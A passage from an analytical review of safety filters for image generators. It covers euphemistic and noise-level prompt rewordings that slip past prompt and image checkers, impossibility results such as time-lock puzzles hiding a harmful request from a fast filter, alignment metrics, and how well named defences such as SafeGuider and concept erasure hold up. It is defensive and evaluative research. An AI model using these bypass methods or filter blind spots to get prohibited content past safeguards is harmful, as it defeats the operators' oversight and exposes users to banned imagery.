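One remedy is to have the filter use the generator's own representation of the prompt. *InGuard* criticises ordinary filters for being "blind to the model's own representations" and puts its checks inside the generator. A small classifier reads the text encoder's embeddings, as in SafeGuider by Qi and colleagues, and sorts prompts into unsafe, risky and benign. Risky prompts go ahead with altered embeddings. Partway through generation, another detector predicts the finished image and stops the process if that image would be prohibited.

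InGuard reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% with five generators on its own benchmark. It equaled or beat conventional filters on safety and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less. These results are promising, but the benchmark barely tests euphemism. Its prompts for protected cartoon characters, for instance, named the characters directly. A description of something that only looked like one of them counted as harmless, so letting every such description through was scored as correct.

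A filter needs more than the generator's text encoder. In Liu and colleagues' test, plain CLIP distance was close to useless, even though the generators also use CLIP. The embeddings may contain the information, but a filter has to learn which part of it matters. The encoder also doesn't fully determine the picture. If newer image models assemble much of the scene from separate words, as Spingarn and colleagues found, a check on the embeddings can miss an object, such as an umbrella, that only takes shape later. That is a good reason to have a check during or after image generation.

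### Two impossibility results

Some researchers have tried to prove that any filter based on meaning must fail. Their theorems are about language models and depend on assumptions that only partly fit image services.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property. This limit also applies to a filter that must judge what a piece of code will do. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. It is also hard to see how it would apply to "a man under a scarlet canopy", since the phrase describes a scene and isn't a program.

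Their main theorem holds without infinite memory. Imagine a service that can output only two things, an umbrella, which is prohibited, and a pineapple, which is permitted. Some users have agreed to read "pineapple" as "umbrella". If coded versions of prohibited outputs are also prohibited, the pineapple must be banned too. The filter can't detect who has made which agreement, so it has to ban everything or nothing. The general proof extends this to larger sets by pairing permitted outputs one-to-one with prohibited ones, so that any permitted output could be a prohibited one in code.

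This requires a model that can carry out any such substitution on request, users who know how to reverse it, and a rule that covers coded content. A ban on pictures of umbrellas doesn't cover coded content, because it concerns what an ordinary viewer sees. If a group of friends wants to look at pineapples and think of umbrellas, the operator has no reason to object. The theorem matters more when a rule is about messages, such as a ban on a hate group's symbols, because the group can always adopt a new one.

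Glukhov and colleagues also note that their strict result doesn't cover filters that look at the input and output together, and that they did not consider filters that use a model's internal representations. Many image services already check both the prompt and the picture.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. The puzzle they use asks for

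$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are primes that only the setter knows. Everyone else has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, keeping the remainder after division by $n$ each time, and more computers don't make this faster. The setter can shorten the exponent by taking its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=3$ and $t=10$, the solver has to do ten squarings. The setter calculates that $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves 4 when divided by 60, and that $3^4=81$ leaves 4 when divided by 77. Ten squarings give the same answer. With realistic numbers, the difference between setter and solver can be enormous.

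In the proof, a user locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model solves the puzzle, which takes time, and carries out the request. A filter that must run much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. So if time-lock puzzles exist, no fast filter can protect this model.

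Ball and colleagues construct this model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They defend the result by noting that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks later. That defence may hold, but no ordinary image generator searches its prompts for puzzles, and a euphemism hides its meaning much less well, since anyone who knows the convention can read it.

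The assumption about speed matters more in practice. When a small classifier screens prompts for a generator that uses a large language model as its encoder, the classifier is worse at interpreting prompts than the encoder is. The operator of an image service can fix this by checking prompts with a language model at least as capable as the encoder. The checker doesn't have to produce images, which takes up much of the generator's computation.

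### Looking at the finished picture

Ball and colleagues' second theorem is that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can distinguish from harmless ones. But they note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem matters only where harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

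An umbrella is not hard to recognise in a picture. All the descriptions that the prompt checker missed produce the same sort of object, with a dome, ribs and a handle, and the image checker only has to recognise that. The variety of wordings that makes prompts hard to check mostly disappears once the picture exists.

*Adversarial Nibbler* similarly found that text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that people considered unsafe, while image classifiers missed about 14% of the pictures. Quaye and colleagues suggest that these prompts may lead to pictures unlike the ones the classifiers trained on, or to subtler kinds of harm. Better detectors may miss fewer. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of 6,432 risky prompts with a written reason for each label, reports that a detector using such reasons clearly outperformed existing ones, although the team was testing its own method.

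Some kinds of harm are easier to recognize than others. Participants in the competition marked 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters chose that label for 769. The corresponding numbers were 322 and 214 for violent or graphic pictures, and 407 and 3 for stereotypes and bias. The raters and participants did not necessarily label the same submissions. Nudity is a fairly clear target for an image checker, but a checker for stereotypes would have to be trained on labels from people who rarely agree that a picture shows one.

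Deceptive pictures of real people are hard to detect for another reason. A picture of a mayor opening an umbrella at a ceremony looks the same whether or not the ceremony took place, so a checker can't identify the deception from the picture alone. The prompt might help if the user writes that the picture is meant to pass for a news photograph, but a careful user can leave that out.

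## Whether the intended scene survives

A reworded prompt can get past every filter and still fail if the picture no longer shows what the original prompt asked for. To find out how often this happens, researchers must judge whether each picture breaks the rules and how much of the original scene is left. They now leave most of this judging to software, which makes mistakes.

### Objects, attributes and relations

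The structure of a scene consists of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For "a man holding a red umbrella in the rain", it looks like this:

```
man ---- holding ----> umbrella ---- red
 |
 +------ in ---------> rain
```

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) turns such a structure into yes-or-no questions. A language model splits the prompt into the smallest checkable facts, writes a question for each, and records which questions depend on others. A model that answers questions about pictures then works through the list. If it finds no umbrella, it skips the question about the umbrella's colour, because such models sometimes deny that an object is there and then describe it anyway.

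The table applies this to three pictures that a generator might draw after someone has reworded the umbrella prompt.

| Question | Needs a "yes" to | Man in the rain, empty hands | Man in the rain, red umbrella on the ground | Blue umbrella in an empty desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a man? | | yes | yes | no |
| 2. Is there an umbrella? | | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Is it raining? | | yes | yes | no |
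| 4. Is the umbrella red? | 2 | skipped | yes | no |
| 5. Is the man holding the umbrella? | 1 and 2 | skipped | no | skipped |
| 6. Is the man in the rain? | 1 and 3 | yes | yes | skipped |
| Share of "yes" | | 3/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The picture of the man with empty hands is allowed, although it keeps half of the scene and the prohibited desert picture keeps only a sixth. An average over the whole scene therefore shows how much of it survives, but not whether the picture is prohibited.

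The intended scene can be lost when the prompt is reworded, through a change of meaning called semantic drift, or when the generator draws the picture. Suppose a prompt for a man walking in the rain under a red umbrella is reworded as "a man walking through a downpour under a scarlet canopy on a stick". If the picture shows a man under a shop awning, it fits the new prompt reasonably well but not the original, so the error comes mostly from the wording. If it shows an empty street, it fits neither prompt, and the generator has failed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the picture with both prompts. For a noise-level prompt, only the comparison with the original makes sense.

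### Why CLIPScore is a poor test of structure

A simpler and older approach compares the whole picture with the whole text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, developed the best-known version to judge captions. CLIP turns the text into an embedding $c$ and the picture into an embedding $v$, and the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

The observed cosines ran from about zero to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. But the meaning of a score can depend on the style of picture. Cho and colleagues note that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

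CLIPScore is good at detecting the wrong object. When Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", it scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. It should therefore be fairly good at distinguishing a man with an umbrella from a man with a balloon.

CLIP does much worse when the words stay the same and only their order changes. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* by giving CLIP a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It chose the correct caption 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and 62% when the captions swapped the attributes of two objects. Guessing would give 50%.

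They trace this to how CLIP learns. During training it has to match each picture with its own caption among many others, and those captions seldom contain the same words in a different order, so recognising the words is enough. When they shuffled the words of every caption, most models still found the right picture almost as often.

A harder test called Winoground uses two pictures and two captions made of the same words, for example "a man under an umbrella" and "an umbrella under a man". A measure scores all four combinations and passes only if both correct ones score higher than both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orders satisfy this, so random scores pass 16.7% of the time. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports 7.8% for CLIPScore and 85.5% for people. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes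 CLIP-type models as slightly above chance on Winoground. That description fits only the easier half of the test, choosing the caption for a given picture, where CLIPScore got 27.8% against 25% for guessing.

CLIP-type models also handle negation poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested them by having them choose among four captions, some containing negations. The best result was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing, and two more recent models did no better. A picture of a man with an umbrella could therefore get a high CLIPScore for "a man in the rain with no umbrella". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found a direction among CLIP's embeddings associated with negation, and adjusting embeddings along it could make the model respond to "no". The embeddings may therefore contain some information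 about negation that the ordinary CLIPScore makes little use of.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to how CLIP matches text to pictures, not to how it represents either one. A generator with a CLIP text encoder may therefore correctly draw a relation that CLIPScore can't check. In a study of rewording, a high CLIPScore is decent evidence that the right objects are present but weak evidence about who is holding what.

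### Asking questions about the picture

Lin and colleagues propose putting the entire prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", and using the probability that a model answers "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid i,\,q(t)),$$

where $i$ is the picture and $q(t)$ is the question made from the text $t$. Their best version scored 46.0% on Winoground, far above CLIPScore but also far below people. On the items with negation it scored 60%, against 0% for CLIPScore. All the published scores for negation are multiples of 20, which suggests that there were very few such items.

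It also did better there than measures that split the prompt into several questions. With the same underlying model, TIFA, an earlier measure of this kind, scored 16.0%, and the scene graph of Cho and colleagues scored 9.8%. Splitting works badly for sentences such as "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", which produced questions like "is the someone talking angrily?". The answering model can also be biased towards "yes". One that Lin and colleagues tried answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". In a study of rewording, such a model would report that objects missing from the image were present.

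On simpler prompts, splitting the prompt into separate questions works slightly better. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) built the prompts in *GenEval 2* from a template, so each one divides cleanly into objects, attributes and relations. Their measure, Soft-TIFA, had an AUC of 0.945 against human verdicts, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore and 0.916 for TIFA. The umbrella prompt is closer to these templates than to Winoground's tangled sentences, so separate questions should suit it, and they also show which part of the scene is missing.

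How the answers are combined matters a great deal when only one part of the scene is banned. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean for Soft-TIFA. Suppose a judge gives the image of the man with empty hands probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for the three facts about the man and the rain, and 0.02 for each of the three facts involving an umbrella. The arithmetic mean is 0.50, but the geometric mean is only 0.14 because it multiplies the values, so any missing part pulls the result down. Neither mean replaces asking whether there is an umbrella in the image.

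Automatic judges also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues had people label pictures from eight generators for GenEval, an older test whose judge combines an object detector with CLIP. People accepted 93.1% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while the automatic judge accepted 75.4%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, a much older generator, the two rates were within three points. The detector had learned from ordinary photographs, and newer generators draw objects in ways those photographs don't cover.

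*EPIC* (2026) provides similar evidence. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval's judge had failed, it accepted 190 of them. The audit covered only failures, so it couldn't reveal pictures that the old judge had wrongly accepted, and the reviewer was another model rather than a person. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which TIFA's scores also differ from human ratings, though its purpose is to promote a competing measure. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* takes the sensible precaution of having a second, unrelated model answer the same questions, and it averages the final scores over four pictures per prompt.

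### What happened to 400 prohibited requests

To test seven generators end to end, Jin and colleagues took 50 requests from each of eight prohibited categories and reworded them with five methods. They left out copyright because people would have found the verdicts hard to verify. GPT-4o judged both whether each picture was prohibited and how well it matched the original request.

The table shows the two fluent methods, which use language models to rewrite prompts, and the more successful of the two noise-level methods. It compares an old generator with a newer one. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

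| | Fluent method A | Fluent method B | Noise-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | | | |
| Passed both checkers | 207 (51.75%) | 228 (57.00%) | 19 (4.75%) |
| Passed, with a prohibited picture | 23 (5.75%) | 33 (8.25%) | 19 (4.75%) |
| Alignment score | 37.20% | 30.00% | 58.42% |
| **FLUX.1-dev** | | | |
| Passed both checkers | 203 (50.75%) | 216 (54.00%) | 17 (4.25%) |
| Passed, with a prohibited picture | 13 (3.25%) | 19 (4.75%) | 17 (4.25%) |
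| Alignment score | 37.44% | 38.84% | 48.82% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fluent methods got past the filters more than ten times as often as the noise-level method, but their end-to-end success was only a little higher. Of the fluent prompts that passed, 11% of method A's and 14% of method B's produced a prohibited picture.

The noise-level method's low bypass rate is partly due to the test itself. Jin and colleagues publish a separate set of instructions, apparently for the prompt checker in this experiment, to block seemingly random strings, nonsensical phrases and deliberate misspellings. The instructions don't mention euphemism or paraphrase, so the checker was instructed to look for only one of the two kinds of rewording. The result is still realistic enough, because an operator could write the same instructions.

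FLUX.1-dev produced fewer prohibited pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although a newer generator might be expected to recover more of the scene from a roundabout description. The two fluent methods had alignment scores no lower than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a failure to follow their prompts probably isn't the reason. FLUX.1-dev may draw prohibited things less readily, but the experiment can't test this. Success rates didn't decline steadily from older to newer models, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had rates of 6.00% and 7.50% for the same two methods. FLUX.1-dev still relies partly on CLIP, so these figures don't show what happens with the latest generators, which process prompts with a full language model.

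The experiment also lacks a baseline, because Jin and colleagues don't report how often the 400 original requests would have produced a prohibited picture with the filters switched off. That rate could be well below 100%. A request for an insult, for example, often depends on words that a picture doesn't contain. In the test by Liu and colleagues, automatic classifiers flagged only 23.2% of the pictures from captions that named a prohibited concept outright. An end-to-end success rate of 5.75% could mean that rewording destroyed most of the prohibited scenes, or that many of the original requests would never have produced a recognisably prohibited picture.

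### Why the alignment scores mislead

The alignment scores are averages over very different groups of pictures, so they may not show that nonsense keeps the scene better than fluent rewriting does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, nonsense scored 58%, against 37% and 30% for the two fluent methods. The noise-level method also scored higher than both fluent methods on the other six generators.

Jin and colleagues define the alignment score as a sum over all the reworded prompts, divided by their number, which would be 400. The printed values don't fit that definition. They do fit an average over the prompts that passed, with each picture scored in tenths of a point:

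$$\frac{77.0}{207}=37.20\%,\qquad \frac{68.4}{228}=30.00\%,\qquad \frac{11.1}{19}=58.42\%.$$

The same pattern reproduces these three methods' scores on all seven generators, so it is hardly a coincidence. It doesn't fit the scores of a method that replaces individual terms, which is another reason to be careful with that method's results.

The noise-level average thus rests on 19 pictures. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the variance is at most $m(1-m)$, so the standard error is at most

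$$\sqrt{\frac{0.584\times0.416}{19}}\approx 0.11.$$

In the worst case, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, wide enough to include method A's 37%. The agreement across seven generators makes chance a less likely explanation, but all seven received rewordings of the same 400 requests, so their results aren't independent.

The comparison also favors the noise-level pictures because a larger share of them succeeded. GPT-4o judged all 19 of them to be prohibited, but only 23 of the 207 from method A. A picture that contains the prohibited thing will usually match a request for it better than one that doesn't. Comparing only the successful pictures from each method would be fairer, but Jin and colleagues don't report those scores separately.

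It is odd that every noise-level prompt that passed the filters also succeeded, on all seven generators. Perhaps an attempt was counted as a bypass only if it also produced a prohibited picture. If so, some noise-level prompts got past the filters without being counted, and the method's bypass rate and alignment score would both need correcting. The prompts that passed a checker instructed to block nonsense may also have been the least nonsensical of the 400.

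For the fluent methods, the average may instead understate how closely the pictures match the original requests, because it excludes pictures that the image checker blocked, which were probably among the closest matches. Method B's prompts passed 234 times on one generator and 216 times on FLUX.1-dev. If the prompt checker gave the same verdicts both times, the image checker must have blocked at least 18 of the FLUX pictures.

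Counting over all 400 requests reverses the order. The sums above then give 19% for method A, 17% for method B and 3% for the noise-level method. This measures how much of the original scenes reaches users, and it favours the fluent methods because many more of their pictures get through. But most of those pictures are allowed, so these percentages are a poor measure of harm.

Jin and colleagues also report a second similarity measure, based on the BLIP model. The noise-level method scores below method A and above method B on all seven generators, but the differences are small. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, method A scores 5.05, the noise-level method 4.88 and method B 4.75. BLIP may also share CLIP's trouble with structure. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a related score got 17.5% on Winoground, barely above chance.

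These results give little support to the claim that semantic rewriting keeps the intended scene. Jin and colleagues describe fluent methods as preserving a prompt's underlying intent, but the images that got through had average alignment scores between 30% and 48%, depending on the method and generator. The results also don't show that nonsense text preserves the scene better.

The results do suggest that fluent rewriting keeps part of the scene but tends to lose the prohibited part. Even if all 23 of method A's prohibited pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had matched their requests perfectly, the other 184 would still have averaged a 29% match. In the umbrella ban example, these would be pictures with the man and the rain but no umbrella.

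Many generators do better with a more detailed version of the user's prompt, so rewriting doesn't have to damage a scene. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge pictures from FLUX.1-dev, rewriting raised the share that matched the original prompt from 73.1% to 95.3%. Those prompts were short and harmless, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the alignment scores. The rewrites also added detail and didn't have to avoid naming anything. Rewrites meant to pass a filter probably damage the scene because they have to leave out the usual word.

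The Adversarial Nibbler competition showed that people can find fluent prompts that keep the prohibited part of the intended scene, though it took many attempts. Participants tried 12,087 different prompts and submitted 1,241, about one in ten. That ratio is only a rough guide to the success rate, because one participant made 7,161 attempts and people may not have submitted every prompt that worked.

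### Prompts that were never prohibited

A test of rewording also goes wrong if the original requests were harmless. The people who relabelled I2P for Jin and colleagues judged 36.3% of its prompts harmless. Another 1,651 (35.1%) concerned copyright, a category missing from the original labels. The other prohibited categories together contained 1,344 prompts (29%), of which only 122 were sexual.

The problem extends beyond I2P. The same study included about 2,000 prompts from DiffusionDB that an automatic score had ranked among the most harmful, and people found more than half of them safe or irrelevant. For 500 prompts derived from the internet forum 4chan, the share was 74%.

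The effect on a reported bypass rate can be large. Let $s$ be the share of harmless prompts in the test set, $b$ the true bypass rate on prohibited ones and $f$ the filter's false-positive rate. The study will then report

$$(1-s)\,b+s\,(1-f).$$

With $s=0.363$, a filter that lets through 20% of prohibited prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones appears to have a bypass rate of 47%, and a perfect filter appears to have a bypass rate of 36%. If the service doesn't ban copyrighted characters, $s$ rises to 0.714 and the perfect filter's apparent bypass rate rises to 71%. This affects any bypass rate calculated from I2P's original labels, including rates for "implicit" or euphemistic prompts, because some papers use I2P as an example of such prompts.

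End-to-end success usually shifts the other way. Harmless prompts seldom produce prohibited pictures, so they add attempts but few successes. If 10% of the truly prohibited prompts succeed and none of the harmless ones do, the reported rate is 6.4%. Mislabelled prompts can therefore create part of the gap between bypass and success that looks like semantic drift. The 400 requests in the end-to-end experiment came from the relabelled collection, so this error shouldn't explain their results.

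A safe prompt can still produce an unsafe picture. In the Nibbler competition, people considered 64% of the pictures unsafe among those whose prompts both the raters and the text classifiers had found safe. Participants were looking for such cases, so the rate in ordinary use must be far lower. Even so, some of the I2P prompts that people relabelled as safe may be useful for testing what a generator draws, though they are unsuitable for testing a prompt checker.

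### Human and automatic verdicts

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the human check of GPT-4o's verdicts reduced the successes from 23 to 22 for fluent method A and from 33 to 32 for method B, and left all 19 for the noise-level method. Jin and colleagues count a success as verified only if both GPT-4o and the people call the picture prohibited, so the check can only lower the count. It removes pictures that GPT-4o wrongly called prohibited but doesn't add any that GPT-4o wrongly passed, so the small drops don't show that GPT-4o and the people agree overall.

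Adding up all seven generators gives a better idea of the first kind of error.

| Method | Prohibited according to GPT-4o | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent method A | 111 | 99 (89%) |
| Fluent method B | 179 | 171 (96%) |
| Noise-level method | 133 | 128 (96%) |
| Second noise-level method | 18 | 7 (39%) |

Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that nonsense text might produce odd outputs that a judge wrongly counts as successes. The results for the second noise-level method fit that suspicion, but those for the first don't. The low figure comes from only 18 pictures, made from as few as two or three requests, so it could also reflect something peculiar about those requests.

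People and classifiers judged every Nibbler submission independently, so the data cover both kinds of error. For pictures, they agreed 86% of the time. The classifiers missed an unsafe picture in 9.9% of all cases and wrongly flagged a safe one in 3.7%. For prompts, they agreed only 59% of the time. The published shares give a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, of about 0.69 for pictures and 0.15 for prompts. Classifiers can therefore stand in for people reasonably well when labeling pictures, but their labels for prompts are a poor basis for deciding which requests were prohibited.

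Quaye and colleagues also report that the image classifiers flagged 77.4% of the pictures generated from the 504 unsafe prompts that the text classifiers had passed, while people flagged 86.7%. Relying on the image classifiers would have understated the success of these rewordings by about nine percentage points.

GPT-4o may be a better judge than those classifiers, although in Jin and colleagues' separate test of image checkers it missed about 14% of prohibited pictures and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. At those error rates, about 20 of the 207 pictures from method A on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be prohibited, rather than the 23 that GPT-4o flagged, because false alarms would slightly outnumber misses. But those 207 had already passed another image checker, so they were probably harder to judge than average. People could estimate how many prohibited pictures GPT-4o missed by checking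 a random sample of the 184 it called harmless.

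## Which defences answer which kind of rewording

A text filter that catches most gibberish can miss most euphemisms, and a generator that no longer draws an umbrella on request may still draw one when given an optimised string. Qi and colleagues compared their defence, SafeGuider, with ten others on vocabulary substitutions, which keep the language natural, and on symbol injections, which usually don't.

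### Ten defences and their blind spots

SafeGuider's detector uses only the encoder's embedding of the end-of-text token, which summarises the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues collected 19,860 of these embeddings, from 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 substitutions and 2,000 injections, and trained a small network on about 80% of them. The network gives each prompt a safety score from 0 to 1 and flags anything at 0.5 or below.

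On the same distance measure, the summaries of the two kinds of rewording are slightly further apart (1.000) than those of injections and harmless captions (0.993). A detector trained only on gibberish would probably not recognise a euphemism.

The table gives percentage failure rates on prompts about sexual content. Substitution B is the sexual part of I2P. The "replaced words" prompts come from a method that swaps individual sensitive terms, so they are the closest here to token-level edits.

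| Defence | Substitution A | Substitution B | Replaced words | Injection A | Injection B | Injection C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Text filters* | | | | | | |
| OpenAI moderation | 96.9 | 91.0 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 70.2 |
| Azure | 83.0 | 82.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 35.3 |
| AWS | 86.0 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 37.9 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| GuardT2I | 26.3 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
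| *Image checker* | | | | | | |
| Safety Checker | 64.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 53.1 | 7.4 | 28.8 |
| *Changes to the generator* | | | | | | |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 21.4 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 51.1 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 32.8 | 55.0 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 91.3 |
| SafeGen | 14.0 | 54.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 41.0 | 70.0 |
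| *SafeGuider's detector* | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A filter counts as failing when it lets a prompt or picture through, but a changed generator counts as failing when an automatic nudity detector flags any of the three pictures it draws for a prompt. Comparing results within a row is therefore safer than comparing a filter with a generator.

All five text filters did worse on Substitution A than on Injection A, and all four changes to the generator did worse on Injection A. OpenAI's text moderation missed 96.9% of the substitutions and 30.3% of the injections, while ESD, the erasure method, failed on 21.4% of the substitutions and 51.1% of the injections. This makes sense, because a text filter can react to odd tokens or explicit fragments, which a good substitution doesn't contain. Erasure weakens the connection between the usual wording and the picture, but an optimised prompt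 can produce the same picture with unusual wording.

The pattern doesn't hold for every set. OpenAI's filter missed 33.0% of the replaced words but 70.2% of Injection C, and the other four text filters also missed more of Injection C. None of the sets contains the same requests in both forms, so a difference between two columns may come from the requests rather than the rewording.

The 96.9% miss rate for Substitution A probably reflects the prompts as much as the filter. Jin and colleagues found that the same moderation service missed 29% of injections made with the method behind Injection A, close to the 30.3% for Injection A itself. But it also missed only 30% of their human-labelled sexual prompts, so Substitution A must contain much subtler requests, or many that aren't sexual at all.

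Mislabelling is a known problem with Substitution B. The people who relabelled I2P found 122 sexual prompts in the collection, but *Disciplined Diffusion* takes 931 nudity-related prompts from it. A filter that caught exactly those 122 would appear to miss 87% of the 931, and the three commercial filters missed between 82% and 91%.

### What SafeGuider's detector may have learned

SafeGuider had the lowest failure rate in every column, including the four sets from sources it was not trained on. It wrongly flagged only 0.70% of one set of harmless captions and 0.15% of another. However, its results on I2P suggest that the detector may respond partly to style.

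It flagged 98.6% of the I2P prompts outside the sexual category. People judged 36.3% of I2P harmless. If that share also holds for this part of the collection, SafeGuider flagged at least 96% of the harmless prompts in it, even if every prompt it let through was harmless:

$$\frac{36.3-1.4}{36.3}\approx 0.96.$$

This is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate below 1% unless the harmless I2P prompts differ from the harmless captions in some other way. Real users of image generators often add instructions about lighting, artists or illustration style, which photo captions don't contain. Every harmless text in SafeGuider's training was a caption, so the detector could have learned to separate captions from image prompts. Running it on harmless prompts from real users, such as those in DiffusionDB, would show whether it did.

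Qi and colleagues also tested prompts adapted with full knowledge of SafeGuider. At most 1.84% of them both passed the detector and produced a prohibited picture. The test used only Injection C, so it provides little evidence about fluent paraphrases adapted in the same way.

SafeGuider can repair a flagged prompt instead of refusing it. It removes words until the detector rates the rest as safe, while keeping the embedding reasonably close to the original. If umbrellas were banned, "a man holding a red umbrella in the rain" might become "a man in the rain". The user gets a picture, but the repair is less reliable than a refusal. On Injection C, the detector missed fewer than 1% of prompts, but the full system's pictures contained about 17% as much detected nudity as the unprotected generator's. An operator who cares most about preventing prohibited pictures is better off refusing flagged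 prompts than repairing them.

### Removing the concept from the generator

Part of the difference between substitutions and injections is present even in the unmodified generator. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew nudity with no defence and with several kinds of concept erasure. Their prompt sets came from the four methods shown in the last four columns above. The table gives failure rates in per cent, with a CLIP score for harmless prompts (higher is better).

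| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Replaced words | Injection A | Injection B | Injection C | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 45.2 | 73.9 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 26.46 |
| SPM | 33.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 71.3 | 26.46 |
| UCE | 6.5 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 33.1 | 26.16 |
| ESD | 0.8 | 8.5 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | 0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 24.78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 23.82 |
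| Distorting Embedding Space | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 25.52 |

The unprotected generator drew nudity for fewer than half of the replaced-word prompts but for nearly all of Injections B and C, so an erased generator starts from a lower rate on replaced words. Dividing ESD's failure rates by the unprotected ones gives 2% for replaced words, 11% for Injection A and 27% for Injections B and C. ESD was weaker against injections, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference.

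The two papers disagree sharply about how well some defences work. ESD failed on 51.1% of Injection A in Qi and colleagues' test and on 8.5% in Ahn and Jung's. Having three pictures per prompt could account for some of this. If each picture independently had an 8.5% chance of showing nudity, the chance of at least one in three would be

$$1-(1-0.085)^3\approx 23\%,$$

which is still less than half of 51.1%. Different settings for the nudity detector might explain the rest. Azure's text filter, for which neither pictures nor nudity detectors matter, missed 2.1% of Injection B in one paper and 44.0% in the other. A failure rate for a named defence on a named set of prompts is evidently not a stable property of the defence.

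Ahn and Jung's own method, Distorting Embedding Space, leaves the part of the generator that draws the picture alone and retrains the text encoder. Adapted to the umbrella ban, it would work like this:

1. Take a prompt about an umbrella and find the harmless prompt whose embedding $s^*$ is least like it, perhaps "a bowl of soup on a table".
2. Subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the embedding $n$ of the word "umbrella", scaled to length one. This gives a target that points away from umbrellas:

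$$t=s^*-\alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}.$$

3. Retrain the encoder so that the umbrella prompt moves to $t$, harmless prompts stay where they were, and the word "umbrella" by itself has the same effect as an empty prompt.

The generator would then draw something like soup when someone asks for an umbrella. Training takes about 90 seconds, and the method adds no time to image generation. On I2P's prompts, the nudity detector found 851 exposed body parts without the defence and 16 with it, of which 15 were feet, bellies or armpits. I2P's label errors matter less here because both counts come from the same prompts.

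The method was trained on readable prompts but also worked on gibberish. The embeddings of the optimised prompts leaned towards the word "nudity" before retraining and away from it afterwards. This defence seems to work against noise-level prompts because they rely on an embedding close to the prohibited one.

A fluent description may not need that, because "a dome of red cloth on thin ribs" can produce an umbrella through its separate parts. None of the sets in the table tests such long descriptions. The method was also less effective on FLUX.1, where it cut the average failure rate from 56.4% to 8.9%, compared with 78.0% to 0.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This may be because FLUX.1 assembles more of the picture from separate words, or because Ahn and Jung retrained its two text encoders independently. Against attacks adapted to the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method failed 6.5% of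 the time on average and 18.3% in the worst case.

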